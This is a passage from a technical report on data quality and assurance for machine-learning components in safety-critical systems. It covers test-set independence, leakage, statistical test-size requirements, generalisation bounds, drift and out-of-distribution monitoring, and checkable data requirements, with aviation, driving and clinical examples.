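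Traceability is most useful after someone finds an error. EASA's list of error sources includes people or tools that remove supposed outliers during cleaning. A record of two aircraft passing 50 feet apart may look like a sensor fault, and a cleaning program may delete it along with the real faults. With a complete history, engineers can find every record the program deleted and restore the genuine encounters. If an audit shows that one annotator misunderstood the instructions, the history also lets engineers recheck only that person's labels instead of all 100,000.

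## Independence and quantity of test data

A team can test a detector on a million correctly labelled images and still learn little about how often it will fail. If the test images closely resemble those in the training set, the detector may succeed only because it has memorised the training images. If the test images all come from a few dozen flights, they provide far less evidence than a million independent tests would.

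### Three definitions of independence

In this table, D is the training set and T is the test set. The source of a record is whatever produced it, such as a flight, a patient, a site or a sensor.

| Definition | Condition | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| No shared records | no record in T is also in D | compare the files |
| No shared source | no source supplies records to both D and T | compare the recorded sources |
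| Statistical independence | D gives no information about T beyond what their common distribution explains | examine how the team collected the data |

In symbols, statistical independence is

Pr(T | D, P) = Pr(T | P),

where P is the distribution that both datasets come from. The *Dataset Definition Standard (DDS)* omits P and calls datasets independent if nobody can predict the data in one by observing another. Taken literally, no useful pair of datasets would qualify, because anyone who has seen training images of runways can predict that the test images will show runways too.

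EASA's criterion of "no common data point" guarantees only the weakest definition of independence. Suppose a camera films landings at 30 frames per second. An airliner approaching at 140 knots moves about 2.4 metres between frames, so consecutive frames look almost identical. The team randomly assigns 80% of the frames to the training set, 10% to the validation set and 10% to the test set. No frame is in two sets, so the data meet EASA's criterion, but about 96% of the test frames have at least one adjacent frame in the training set.

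A program that copied the label of the most similar training image would do very well on this test without being able to find a runway on a new approach. If a detector fails on 0.1% of frames from landings it has seen and on 10% of frames from new ones, the test understates its failure rate on new landings by a factor of a hundred. The team can prevent this by assigning all frames from a landing to the same set.

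The intended use determines how to divide data between the training and test sets. If the system will serve only 50 named runways and the training data include them all, the team only has to keep all data from each landing in the same set. If the system must also work at airports it has never seen, the team has to keep all data from each airport in the same set. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) warns about near-identical images from one sequence, or images from the same parts of a city, appearing in both sets. The Cityscapes dataset avoids both problems by assigning each city to a single set.

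Data from different sources can still be statistically dependent, as when two aircraft land at the same airport on the same foggy morning and meet the same weather. No test can detect every kind of dependence from the data alone, so evidence of independence has to come from the collection procedure, for example, a record showing that the team chose flights at random from a whole year.

Records shared between the training and test sets are sometimes harmless, although for photographs an exact copy is almost always a mistake. The VerticalCAS developers want their networks to reproduce the whole score table. If they train on all of it, every test state from the table will also be in the training set. EASA's criterion would require them to leave some states out of training, which helps estimate performance between the grid points but gives the networks less to learn from. Removing repeated states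 from a random test sample would also change its proportions.

### Leakage in published research

When information about the test data reaches the model during development, this is usually called data leakage. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022), a survey by Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, collected 20 papers that reported errors in machine-learning research across 17 scientific fields. Leakage was a problem in every field, and the errors affected 329 studies. Six of the 20 papers described more than one type of leakage.

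The survey presents its count as a lower bound, partly because errors in a study's code may not be apparent from the published text. It shows that researchers in many fields made the same mistake and that reviewers didn't stop them, but it can't show what share of all studies have leakage, because it drew on a search for papers that reported failures.

A battery dataset from May 2026 shows how leakage can occur without duplicates. *MagBridge-Battery* (2026) contains 6,760 magnetic signals for diagnosing lithium-ion batteries, and a check found no two identical signals. It comes with two ways of dividing the data. One assigns each physical battery to a single set. The other divides the data by record, so 59 batteries appear in more than one set. In 292 cases, this second version also puts an artificial anomaly in a different set from the signal it was made from. The developers warn that models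 trained on this version will look artificially strong, and they include it only so that others can measure the effect. Neither version has a data point in more than one set, so both would meet EASA's criterion.

The DDS recommends keeping modified copies in the same set as their originals, which would have kept those 292 pairs together. *Beyond Plausible Prediction* (2026) presents a safety benchmark for models that predict how websites respond to actions. Its developers grouped records by source and scenario, searched for examples with the same meaning as well as identical text, and found no overlap between the training, development and test sets. This is better evidence than a search for duplicates, but it depends on how well the program recognises examples with the same meaning.

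### Using one test set repeatedly

A test set can lose its independence even if it was properly separated from the training data, because developers learn from the test results. If they test a model, study its failures, retrain it and test it again, the new model depends on the test data even though it was never trained on them. EASA therefore warns that this cycle may invalidate the test set and require a new one. Cima and colleagues allow developers to evaluate several models on the same test set, but only under careful control.

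Even using test data only to choose between finished models makes the test less reliable. Suppose a test is strict enough that a model with an unacceptable failure rate passes only 5% of the time. If the team tests 20 such models and their failures are unrelated, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

If the team fixes the number of models k in advance, it can correct for testing several models by dividing the permitted 5% error probability by k. The number of failure-free tests required grows much more slowly than k. For a claim of at most 1 failure in 100,000, it rises from about 300,000 for one model to 600,000 for 20 models and 990,000 for 1,000 models.

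The correction becomes much harder when the results influence the next model. The DDS recommends keeping the test set secret until the model is fully validated, and having the test team decide how much information to give the developers. If the team reports only "pass" or "fail" and the developers stop at the first pass, the correction for k attempts still works, because at the tenth attempt they know only that the previous nine failed. But if the developers see the failing images, they can adapt the model to those images in so many ways that a small fixed k no longer accounts for them.

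According to *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, repeated testing can make the performance estimate unreliable even if it does not lead developers to choose the wrong model. That may be tolerable in a competition, where the ranking matters most, but a safety claim depends on the estimate itself.

### How many tests a claim needs

The amount of test data needed depends on the claim it must support. For example, a test set is large enough to support the claim that the failure rate p is at most p₀ if the upper bound on p that engineers calculate from it is no greater than p₀.

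Suppose a component passes n independent tests, chosen in the proportions of real operation. The probability of this is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which such a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

| Claim at 95% confidence | Failure-free tests needed |
|---|---|
| at most 1 failure in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| at most 1 failure in 100,000 | 299,572 |
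| at most 1 failure in 1 billion | about 3 billion |

Aviation engineers limit catastrophic failures on a large aircraft to roughly one per billion flight hours. If each test is an hour of flight, demonstrating this rate would take about 3 billion tests. A single aircraft flying continuously would need about 340,000 years to complete them. A fleet of 10,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need a century, and the software would have to stay unchanged throughout.

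A component that only just satisfies the claim, with a true failure rate of 1 in 100,000, has only a 5% chance of passing 299,572 tests in a row. To have a 90% chance, it needs a failure rate of about 1 in 2.8 million, 28 times better than the team is trying to show.

A team can allow for one failure by planning a larger test. The bound after one failure is about 4.74/n, so supporting the claim of 1 in 100,000 then takes about 474,000 tests. But the team has to choose this plan at the start. If it plans for 300,000 tests and extends to 474,000 only after seeing a failure, a component exactly at the limit passes 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

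No comparable formula gives the amount of training data a network needs, because that amount depends on the task and the training method. In *Increasing Confidence in Machine Learned (ML) Functional Behavior*, a paper on naval weapon systems, Nagy (2021) proposes judging a training set by whether its attributes match the operating environment, including missing and sparse inputs. This is a sensible guide for collecting data, but only testing can show whether the trained component is good enough.

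### One claim for each cell

An average failure rate can be low even if the component often fails in one part of the operating domain. For VerticalCAS, a team might therefore want to show that the failure rate is at most 1 in 1,000 in each of the 76,416 cells left in the completeness study. A failure here means that the network gives a different advisory from the score table. Each cell needs 2,995 failure-free tests, for a total of 228,865,920.

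The existing 1.97 million rows are far too few. Even if the team could spread them evenly, each cell would get about 26 rows, and 26 tests without a failure give an upper bound of 11% on the failure rate.

The total of 229 million tests is enough for the combined claim as long as a failure in any cell defeats the whole claim. A bad cell then has at most a 5% chance of passing, however many cells there are. The team needs more tests if it instead keeps the cells that pass and removes the others from the operating domain. Out of 1,000 cells with failure rates just above the limit, about 50 would pass by luck. To be 95% confident that no bad cell remains, the team would need 14,233 tests per cell, or about 1.1 billion altogether.

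Passing with no failures is also very demanding. For a 90% chance of passing, the average failure rate across the cells must be below about 1 in 2 billion, even though the claim for each cell is only 1 in 1,000. Allowing one failure per cell is more realistic and requires about 4,740 tests per cell, or 362 million in total.

These numbers are manageable for VerticalCAS because a computer can run a small network millions of times and look up the intended advisory each time. The developers can even compare the networks with the table at all 36 million grid states, which gives an exact failure rate at those states, so they need sampling only for the points in between. A team that needs real flights or hand-labelled images cannot test on this scale and will have to use fewer, larger cells or accept weaker claims.

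### Correlated tests

In the 3/n rule, n is the number of independent tests, so the DDS requires independence within each dataset as well as between datasets. Consecutive video frames violate this requirement because whatever makes a detector fail on one frame will probably still be present in the next.

Effective sample size is the number of independent tests that would be about as informative as the correlated ones. If n records come in groups of m, and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two tests in the same group, then

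n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

Suppose a detector passes on all 300,000 frames from 1,000 landings, with 300 frames from each.

| Correlation ρ | Effective number of tests | Approximate 95% bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300,000 | 0.001% |
| 0.01 | 75,188 | 0.004% |
| 0.1 | 9,709 | 0.03% |
| 0.5 | 1,993 | 0.15% |
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.3% |

Even a correlation of 0.01 between failures makes the bound four times weaker. A team that has observed no failures can't estimate this correlation. It could use the correlation between detection scores instead, but the scores may vary from frame to frame even when one unusual shadow causes a failure in all 300 frames.

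The safest solution is to count landings. If 1,000 independently chosen landings contain no failed frame, then at 95% confidence fewer than 0.3% of all landings would contain one. This bound requires no assumption about frames within a landing. If every landing has the same number of frames, the share of failed frames is also below 0.3%. Testing more frames from the same landings makes the test more thorough, but tightening the bound requires more landings.

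The same applies to successive rows of the VerticalCAS database. A team comparing a network with the table can avoid the problem by drawing separate states at random. If the team wants to show that the advisories prevent collisions, each complete encounter counts as one test.

### Generalisation bounds

Objective LM-04 of EASA's concept paper asks for something different, a limit on how much worse a model may perform in operation than it did on its training data. The generalisation gap is the difference between these two error rates, and a generalisation bound is a limit that holds with a stated probability. EASA gives this example:

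gap < √[(d ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n].

n is the number of training records, and the bound holds with probability 1 − δ. The VC dimension d measures how flexible a type of model is. It is the largest number of inputs to which models of that type can assign every possible combination of yes-or-no answers. Rules that answer "yes" above some altitude and "no" below it have a VC dimension of 1. For a large neural network, the VC dimension can be in the millions or more.

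Suppose a pedestrian detector has a VC dimension of 1 million, trains on 1 million independent images and makes no errors on them. With δ = 0.05, the formula gives √0.693, or 0.83. The team can conclude only that the detector will be wrong less than 83% of the time, which is a weak guarantee given that a coin toss would be wrong 50% of the time. The usual textbook version of the formula adds 1 to the first logarithm, which raises the bound to 130%, a limit any detector satisfies. With 100,000 images, EASA's version requires the square root of a negative number. To bring the gap below 1 percentage point, the team would need about 124 billion images.

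EASA recognises that such bounds are often too loose for large networks. EASA's MLEAP project calculated several newer kinds of bound for its three aviation tasks. The table gives the smallest value for each task.

| Task | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Finding dents in aircraft | 2,250 | 15 |
| Transcribing air traffic control speech | 810 | 7 |
| Avoiding drone collisions (ACAS Xu) | 0.02 | 0.008 |

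The consortium describes the bounds for dents and speech as vacuous, meaning they rule out nothing of interest. The ACAS Xu bounds are much tighter because that network has only about 13,000 parameters and a huge amount of training data. But they limit the average error in the scores, and the scores of the best two commands for a drone may differ by only 1%. Errors of slightly more than 0.5% in opposite directions would then reverse their order, so even a tight bound on the average doesn't guarantee the right command.

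EASA suggests using a large test set for now, because a bound calculated from test data doesn't depend on the network's complexity. The MLEAP report uses the formula

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

for the number of tests that puts the true error rate within ε of the observed one. For ε = 0.0001 and 99% confidence, it requires about 265 million tests. If the team expects no failures, this is far more than it needs. By the same reasoning as the 3/n rule, about 46,000 failure-free tests show at 99% confidence that the failure rate is at most 0.0001. The larger number covers every possible error rate, including those near 50%, where results vary most by chance.

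*Tightening the Evaluation of PAC Bounds Using Formal Verification Results* (2024) uses proofs about a network's robustness to tighten its generalisation bound without enlarging the evaluation set. This could help with small networks, for which such proofs are feasible, but it still relies on the assumption that the data represent operating conditions.

### Ways to reduce the number of tests

The 3/n rule uses only a component's test results, which gives engineers a reason to object that 3 billion tests is an absurd requirement. They could also use what else they know about the component, but each way of doing so adds an assumption.

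**Prior evidence.** Conservative Bayesian methods combine test results with earlier confidence, based for example on proofs or on experience with similar components. Suppose engineers are justified in being θ confident that the failure rate is at most ε, a value well below the required p₀. The method assumes the least favourable beliefs that fit this statement. After n failure-free tests, confidence that the rate is at most p₀ is then at least

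θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p₀)ⁿ].

If a team is already 90% confident (θ) that the failure rate is at most 1 in a million (ε), about 83,000 failure-free tests raise its confidence in a rate of at most 1 in 100,000 (p₀) to 95%. The 3/n rule requires 300,000. If θ is only 50%, the team needs about 327,000 tests, which is more than the 3/n rule requires. For a claim of 1 in a billion, a team with 90% prior confidence in a rate of 1 in 10 billion still needs about 830 million tests. Most of the 95% confidence comes from the prior evidence, so someone has to justify the 90%.

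In importance sampling, a simulator generates dangerous encounters more often than they occur in operation and gives each a smaller weight in the result to compensate. Suppose dangerous encounters make up 1 in 1,000 encounters in operation, and failures can happen only in them. The team can then support an overall failure rate of at most 1 in 100,000 by showing a rate of at most 1 in 100 among dangerous encounters, which takes 299 failure-free tests.

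The saving depends almost entirely on that condition. Suppose half the tests are dangerous encounters and half are ordinary ones. Each ordinary test then counts almost twice, because ordinary encounters make up 99.9% of operation but only 50% of the tests. If a failure could happen in any encounter, n tests without a failure give a bound of about 6/n, which is worse than ordinary sampling. The team therefore needs an independent argument that the component is safe in ordinary encounters, such as a proof that no advisory could bring the aircraft together in the time available. It must also estimate the share of dangerous encounters accurately. If they are really 1 in 100 rather than 1 in 1,000, the overall bound is ten times weaker.

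Subset simulation estimates the probability of rare failures in stages. If one encounter in ten brings the aircraft within 1,000 feet, one in ten of those brings it within 500 feet, and so on for four stages, the final event has a probability of 1 in 10,000, but each stage only requires estimating a probability of 1 in 10. Stefani and colleagues cite work by Höhndorf and colleagues that combines this method with a statistical model of the operating domain. Subset simulation works well when danger builds up gradually, but a neural network can also give a bad advisory in a small, isolated region, with nothing nearby to guide the search there.

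**Simulation and synthetic data.** *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil et al., 2025) describes synthetic data as a way to produce rare or hazardous situations in large numbers. One example is Adver-City, a dataset that recreates dangerous roads from real accident reports and adds glare and heavy fog. Such data are valuable for finding failures, because a failure in fog is worth investigating regardless of how often fog occurs.

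Using them to estimate a failure rate is harder. If the simulated and real inputs are a total variation distance t apart, then

real failure rate ≤ simulated failure rate + t.

Even a remarkably good simulator, within 1 percentage point of reality, could support only a claimed failure rate of about 1 in 100, however many simulated tests the component passed. To support a claim of 1 in 100,000 this way, the gap t between the simulator and reality would have to be below 0.001 percentage points. By Hoeffding's inequality, measuring the share of even one condition that precisely takes about 18 billion real observations.

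The inequality describes the worst case, in which every difference between simulation and reality causes a failure. Engineers can make a narrower argument by recreating real encounters in the simulator and checking whether the component behaves the same way in the real and simulated versions. This is more convincing than a general claim of realism, but it covers only the kinds of encounter that have been recorded.

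Training and test data also share a source when the same simulator generates both. If the simulator draws wet runways without reflections, a detector can learn to rely on their absence and then pass every simulated test. The team can discover this only by testing on real recordings or on images from a separately developed simulator.

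## Whether the data still describe operation after deployment

Test images from real landings show operating conditions at the time they were recorded. Airlines then open new routes and hospitals adopt new treatments, while the dataset stays the same. Representativeness can therefore be lost after deployment, because it compares the data with operating conditions, unlike the absence of duplicate records, which depends only on the files. If p is the distribution of the data, qₜ is the operating distribution at time t, and d measures the distance between distributions, the team showed at approval that d(p, q₀) ≤ ε, but safety at time t depends on whether d(p, qₜ) ≤ ε.

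If the total variation distance between the data and operation was at most 7 points at approval and the tolerance is 10, then by the triangle inequality the data remain representative as long as operation changes by no more than 3 points. After a larger change, the data may no longer be representative, and someone has to check again.

### The kinds of drift

Drift can affect the inputs x, the frequency of the correct outputs y, or the relation between them. The inputs alone have changed if

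pₜ(x) ≠ p₀(x) and pₜ(y | x) = p₀(y | x).

If a new type of aircraft that climbs steeply enters service, VerticalCAS will encounter high vertical rates more often. The score table will still give the right advisory for each state, but the networks may fail more often if they approximate the table poorly at high rates.

The frequency of outcomes has changed if

pₜ(y) ≠ p₀(y) and pₜ(x | y) = p₀(x | y).

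Suppose a hospital model raises an alert for 80% of patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and for 10% of other patients. When 10% of patients have sepsis, 47% of alerts are correct. If the share of patients with sepsis falls to 2%, only 14% of alerts are correct, and nurses may start to ignore them, even though the disease looks the same as before.

The relation has changed if

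pₜ(y | x) ≠ p₀(y | x).

If more intruders start to carry equipment that tells them to climb or descend too, the same altitudes, rates and time may call for a different advisory. Part of the score table would then be out of date.

Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark*, call a change in the inputs alone "virtual drift" and a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes, p(y | x), "real drift". They note that a change in the frequency of outcomes can also alter p(y | x). In the sepsis example, the probability that a patient with an alert has sepsis fell from 47% to 14%.

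### What a monitor can detect without labels

A deployed component receives its inputs immediately, but the correct outputs may arrive weeks later or never. A monitor that uses only inputs can't detect a change that affects only the relation between inputs and correct outputs. If the input distribution p(x) stays the same, so does the distribution of the monitor's readings, and it raises alarms no more often than its usual false-alarm rate. Monitoring the model's outputs doesn't help, because the model calculates them from the inputs.

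Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026) tested 14 monitors in *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* by introducing changes at known points in seven real datasets. They scored each monitor by F1, which combines the share of alarms that are right with the share of changes detected. One monitor that checked only the inputs scored 0.98 when the researchers abruptly reordered the features and 0 when they swapped labels. It scored only 0.02 when they removed every record in which a chosen feature exceeded its median, although this changes the inputs drastically. An input monitor can therefore miss changes that are in principle detectable from the inputs. The literature review *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025) points out that input monitors can also raise alarms about harmless changes.

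A change in the frequency of outcomes can sometimes be detected without labels. If the hospital model catches 80% of sepsis cases and wrongly flags 10% of other patients, it raises alerts for a share 0.1 + 0.7π of all patients, where π is the share with sepsis. When π falls from 10% to 2%, the alert rate falls from 17% to 11.4%, and the hospital can calculate π from the alert rate. But this works only if the 80% and 10% rates still hold, which the hospital can't confirm without diagnoses.

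*Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) presents a monitor designed to flag harmful changes and ignore harmless ones. Its guarantees require assumptions that rule out a change in the relation between inputs and labels while the distribution of inputs stays the same.

Late labels delay the detection of a changed relation between inputs and labels. In *What Changed*, Oda (2026) simulated streams of 20,000 records with a change halfway through. The monitor took 1,300 records to detect a changed relation when labels were immediate, 2,300 when they arrived 1,000 records late, and 3,300 when they arrived 2,000 records late. The delay did not affect its detection of changed inputs. VerticalCAS developers can look up labels immediately in the score table, but those labels can't reveal a changed relation because the table still contains the old relation.

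### From "up to date" to a monitoring requirement

The requirement "the data shall be up to date" has no test, but two objectives in EASA's concept paper come closer to providing one. Under SA-02, the applicant identifies which data to record in service so that engineers can spot declining performance and check design assumptions, including those about the operating domain. Under SA-03, the applicant defines "metrics, target values, thresholds and evaluation periods" to guarantee that those assumptions hold. The applicant should also be able to find the cause of a problem and trigger a correction.

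EASA sets no values and doesn't ask for a false-alarm rate or a maximum detection delay. An applicant could therefore choose a threshold so high that the monitor almost never raises an alarm. "Guarantee" is also too strong a word for a check that relies on samples. A complete requirement for VerticalCAS might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Part | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Measured quantity | share of encounters in which the intruder climbs or descends faster than 2,000 ft/min; 10% at approval |
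| Threshold | alarm when a running score reaches 9.2 |
| False alarms | on average, at most one per 10,000 encounters while the share is 10% |
| Detection delay | at most 480 encounters, with 95% probability, after a rise to 20% |
| Action | within a week, engineers find the cause, retest the networks at high rates and decide whether to restrict their use |

Crossing a monitoring threshold should not automatically trigger retraining. *High Time for Pathology AI* recommends separate warning and stop thresholds that lead to an investigation, a suspension or a supervised update, with retraining as an option once the cause is known. Oda's simulations support this. When only the inputs had changed, retraining used 2,000 labels and raised accuracy from 89.4% to 89.6%. When the relation between inputs and labels had changed, retraining raised accuracy from 60.4% to 86.2% in one set of streams. Suspension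 also needs care, because switching off a collision-avoidance system is dangerous unless another system can take over.

### Trading false alarms for delay

The running score in this example comes from a method called CUSUM, short for cumulative sum. After each encounter x, the monitor updates the score S by the rule

S ← max(0, S + ln(p₁(x)/p₀(x))),

where p₀ is the distribution at approval and p₁ is the one it should detect. An encounter with a steep climb or descent adds ln(0.2/0.1) = 0.693, and any other encounter subtracts 0.118. While the share is 10%, the score tends to fall by 0.037 per encounter and keeps returning to zero. If the share rises to 20%, the score climbs by 0.044 per encounter on average, which is the KL divergence between the new distribution and the old one.

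Let γ be the required average number of encounters between false alarms. According to *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026), when γ is large no monitor can have an average delay much shorter than

ln γ / KL(p₁‖p₀).

CUSUM with a threshold of ln γ meets the false-alarm limit and comes close to this delay, as *Window-Limited CUSUM for Sequential Change Detection* (2022) explains. The table assumes the fleet has 100 independent encounters a day. Its delays are upper limits on the average, and the last column is for a monitor designed to detect the smaller change.

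| Threshold | Average time between false alarms (at least) | Delay after a rise to 20% | Delay after a rise to 12% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.9 | 10 days | 1.7 days | 34 days |
| 9.2 | 100 days | 2.2 days | 45 days |
| 11.5 | 1,000 days | 2.7 days | 56 days |
| 13.8 | 10,000 days | 3.3 days | 67 days |

For a rise to 20%, making false alarms ten times rarer adds only about half a day to the detection delay. The size of the change matters far more, since a rise to 12% takes about 20 times as long to detect as a rise to 20%. A requirement that sets a maximum delay without specifying the smallest change to be detected is therefore impossible to meet.

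Engineers rarely know the new distribution in advance. For quantities with known limits, *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means* (2026) describes a monitor whose delay also grows only with ln γ, without knowing the distribution before or after the change. Dependence between records is harder to handle. In *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026), thresholds set on shuffled data gave false-alarm rates of 68% to 99% on two real streams in their natural order, because the inputs were already changing in ways the monitors weren't meant to report. Thresholds set on unshuffled data removed these alarms, but the monitors then missed nearly all the faults the researchers introduced.

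The trade-off between avoiding false alarms and detecting changes quickly and reliably is less favourable in tests on realistic data than in the table. *KAISEN* (2026) applied CUSUM to clinical risk models for 16 diseases, in 48 runs. Doubling the threshold reduced false alarms from 59 to 11, but it also raised the average delay from 1.5 to 2.9 monitoring windows and lowered the number of changes detected from 41 to 38.

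Iovine and colleagues compared ten monitors on 16 datasets and found none that was best at everything. A monitor can also behave very differently from one model to another. On one simulated stream, a monitor called DDM averaged about 238,000 records between false alarms when it tracked one model's errors, and 1,400 when it tracked another's. A team therefore has to measure the false-alarm rate with its own model.

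In Cerqueira and colleagues' benchmark, the best monitor detected 58% of abrupt label swaps on average, with an F1 of 0.37. Another detected all of them, but more than 90% of its alarms were false. The monitors were tested with every label available immediately, so deployed monitors would probably do worse.

Small batches cause false alarms too. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days without drift to test the population stability index, a common industry measure that adds the KL divergences in both directions. At the usual alarm limit of 0.2, batches of 50 records triggered alarms on all 30 days, while batches of 200 triggered them on 1.6 days on average. With ten bins and 50 records, chance alone produces an index of about 0.18. Singh concludes that correcting for the number of features reduces false alarms for other measures, but the published counts are identical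 with and without the correction.

### Inputs outside the operating domain

A drift monitor needs many records to determine whether the data have drifted, but a single input from outside the operating domain can cause an accident. Engineers therefore also use runtime monitors, which check each input before the system acts on the output. EASA expects the applicant to detect inputs outside the domain and to provide another function that keeps the system safe, with alerts to the crew where necessary. For VerticalCAS, a short program can check whether the five inputs are within their ranges, and its result is wrong only if the sensor readings are wrong.

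Images are harder to check because no list of ranges describes them. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, distinguish monitors that check the operating conditions from those that check whether an input resembles the training data and those that look for abnormal behaviour in the model. They tried these monitors on runway detection. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes discarding a position estimate if the features that the network normally relies on are missing from its internal representation. This could catch a confident but baseless estimate from an image that looks normal.

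Many of these monitors are limited by what a network has learned. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a classifier trained on cats and dogs, which may confidently label an airplane a cat if the picture contains features that separate cats from dogs. Larger models, more data and training on examples of unfamiliar objects don't remove the problem. The National Academies explain that networks learn only the features their training task requires, so they may represent a new kind of object exactly like a familiar one. Engineers can test a monitor on unfamiliar objects they have collected, but they can't check before deployment whether these resemble those that will appear in operation.

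Detection is also harder because out-of-domain inputs are rare. Suppose 1 landing in 10,000 is outside the domain, and a monitor flags 95% of these but also 1% of normal landings. In a million landings, it would raise 95 justified alarms and about 10,000 false ones, so crews would soon learn to distrust it.

Where possible, it is better to check the operating conditions with instruments that don't rely on the camera. Satellite navigation can confirm that the aircraft is approaching one of 50 approved runways, and the airport can report the visibility. The image monitor then only has to detect conditions that these checks don't cover, such as an unfamiliar vehicle on the runway.

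### Deployed systems that got worse

In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) followed four clinical AI systems in one healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months. Nobody changed the models or their alert thresholds. AUROC is the probability that a model estimates a higher risk for a random patient who has the outcome than for one who doesn't. A calibration slope of 1 is ideal, and a lower slope means the risk estimates are too extreme.

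| System | AUROC before deployment | AUROC after six months | Slope before deployment | Slope after six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: deterioration in hospital | 0.82 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.71 |
| B: sepsis | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.69 |
| C: diagnosis from laboratory data | 0.84 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.85 |
| D: outcomes after imaging | 0.86 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.89 |

The figures for "after six months" cover the whole period from then on. In systems A and B, the slope fell noticeably in the first six months, while AUROC barely changed, so a team that monitored only AUROC would have noticed the problem late. The decline was associated much more strongly with missing and delayed inputs than with changes in patient demographics. Missing inputs are visible immediately, whereas confirmed diagnoses for system C took two to eight weeks. The study can't prove that missing inputs caused the decline, but counting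 them is an easy way to get an early warning.

An abrupt change in patients can overwhelm a system within weeks. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) studied the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used warning system, as COVID-19 arrived. The system raised alerts for 9% of patients a day three weeks before the first COVID-19 cases and 21% three weeks after. The number of patients had fallen by 35%, partly because hospitals cancelled routine surgery, but this could have raised the share to 14% at most, even if none of the missing patients would have triggered an alert. The University of Michigan paused the alerts after nurses complained.

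Wong and colleagues didn't measure accuracy. The remaining patients were sicker, so the extra alerts may have been correct. The alert rate showed that conditions had changed, but finding out whether the model had become worse would have required comparing its alerts with diagnoses.

Regular retraining may help with gradual change. In *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, retraining every six months raised the average AUROC over six years from 0.875 to 0.893. Retraining every three months brought no further benefit (0.892).

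### When the system changes its own data

A deployed system can change the data that engineers later use to judge it, an effect that *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) calls performativity. Suppose a model flags 1,000 patients, 300 of whom would deteriorate without treatment, and treatment prevents half of these cases. The records show only 150 deteriorations, so even accurate predictions of untreated risk would appear to be twice the true risk. If developers retrain the model on these records, it will give similar patients lower scores, and doctors may no longer treat them in time.

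This could explain part of the decline Kopanitsa measured. In all four systems, the calibration intercept became negative, which usually means predicted risks are too high on average. Successful prevention would also make the intercept negative.

*Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) shows that engineers can monitor a risk prediction model through patients who receive only standard care if they make one of two assumptions. The first is that treated and untreated patients with the same recorded characteristics would have fared equally well without treatment. The second is that any bias from doctors' choices about whom to treat stays constant over time. Engineers can't confirm either assumption from the records alone. The method also has little statistical power if doctors treat nearly everyone in the group where the model has become worse.

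VerticalCAS has the same problem. When a pilot follows an advisory and the aircraft pass safely, the record doesn't show whether they would have collided otherwise. Engineers can save the state just before the first advisory, when the system hasn't yet influenced the encounter, and simulate what would have happened without the advisory.

The operating distribution therefore depends on the model f in use, and the requirement for test data becomes

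d(p, q_f) ≤ ε.

Replacing f with a new model changes q_f immediately, even if the traffic stays the same. If the new networks advise pilots to climb earlier, for example, small vertical gaps become rarer in the last seconds of an encounter, so recordings made with the old networks contain too many of them. VerticalCAS developers can simulate new encounters with the new networks. A hospital usually can't simulate its doctors' reactions, so it has to introduce the update gradually and collect new data as it goes.

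## Writing data requirements that software can check

A program can't check whether a dataset has "sufficient" examples of pedestrians until someone specifies how many, of what kind and in which file. Engineers add these details in stages, starting from an accident they want to prevent, and different people often make the decisions at different stages.

### From a missed pedestrian to a formula

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) documents this route in unusual detail. SMIRK is a prototype emergency braking system for a simulated car. When its radar detects an object ahead, a neural network decides from a camera image whether the object is a pedestrian. The hazard analysis found that the system could miss a pedestrian or brake for no reason. To prevent misses, the team required the network to identify pedestrians whenever the radar data indicates a collision in less than 4 seconds. The team took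 the 4-second threshold from earlier research and checked it against braking distances.

The network can't meet this requirement reliably without suitable training data. The table shows an informal data requirement rewritten in stages. Only the second row comes from SMIRK. The others are invented to show which decisions remain.

| Requirement | Judgement added | Who makes it |
|---|---|---|
| The data shall show pedestrians at sufficient distances. | Distance affects detection. | Requirements engineer |
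| The data shall show crossing pedestrians at all distances from 10 to 100 m. | The limits | SMIRK team, adapting an earlier study |
| Every 10 m interval shall contain examples. | The width of the intervals | Camera engineer |
| Every interval shall contain at least 30 crossings by each type of pedestrian. | The number, and counting crossings instead of images | Safety engineer and statistician |
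| The training set alone shall meet this requirement. | The dataset | Safety engineer |

As a formula, the last version is

∀k ∈ K, ∀b ∈ {1, …, 9}: N(k, b) ≥ 30.

K is the set of pedestrian types. N(k, b) is the number of crossings in the training set in which a pedestrian of type k appears in at least one image at a distance between 10b and 10(b + 1) metres. A short program can count these crossings and list every combination of k and b that has too few.

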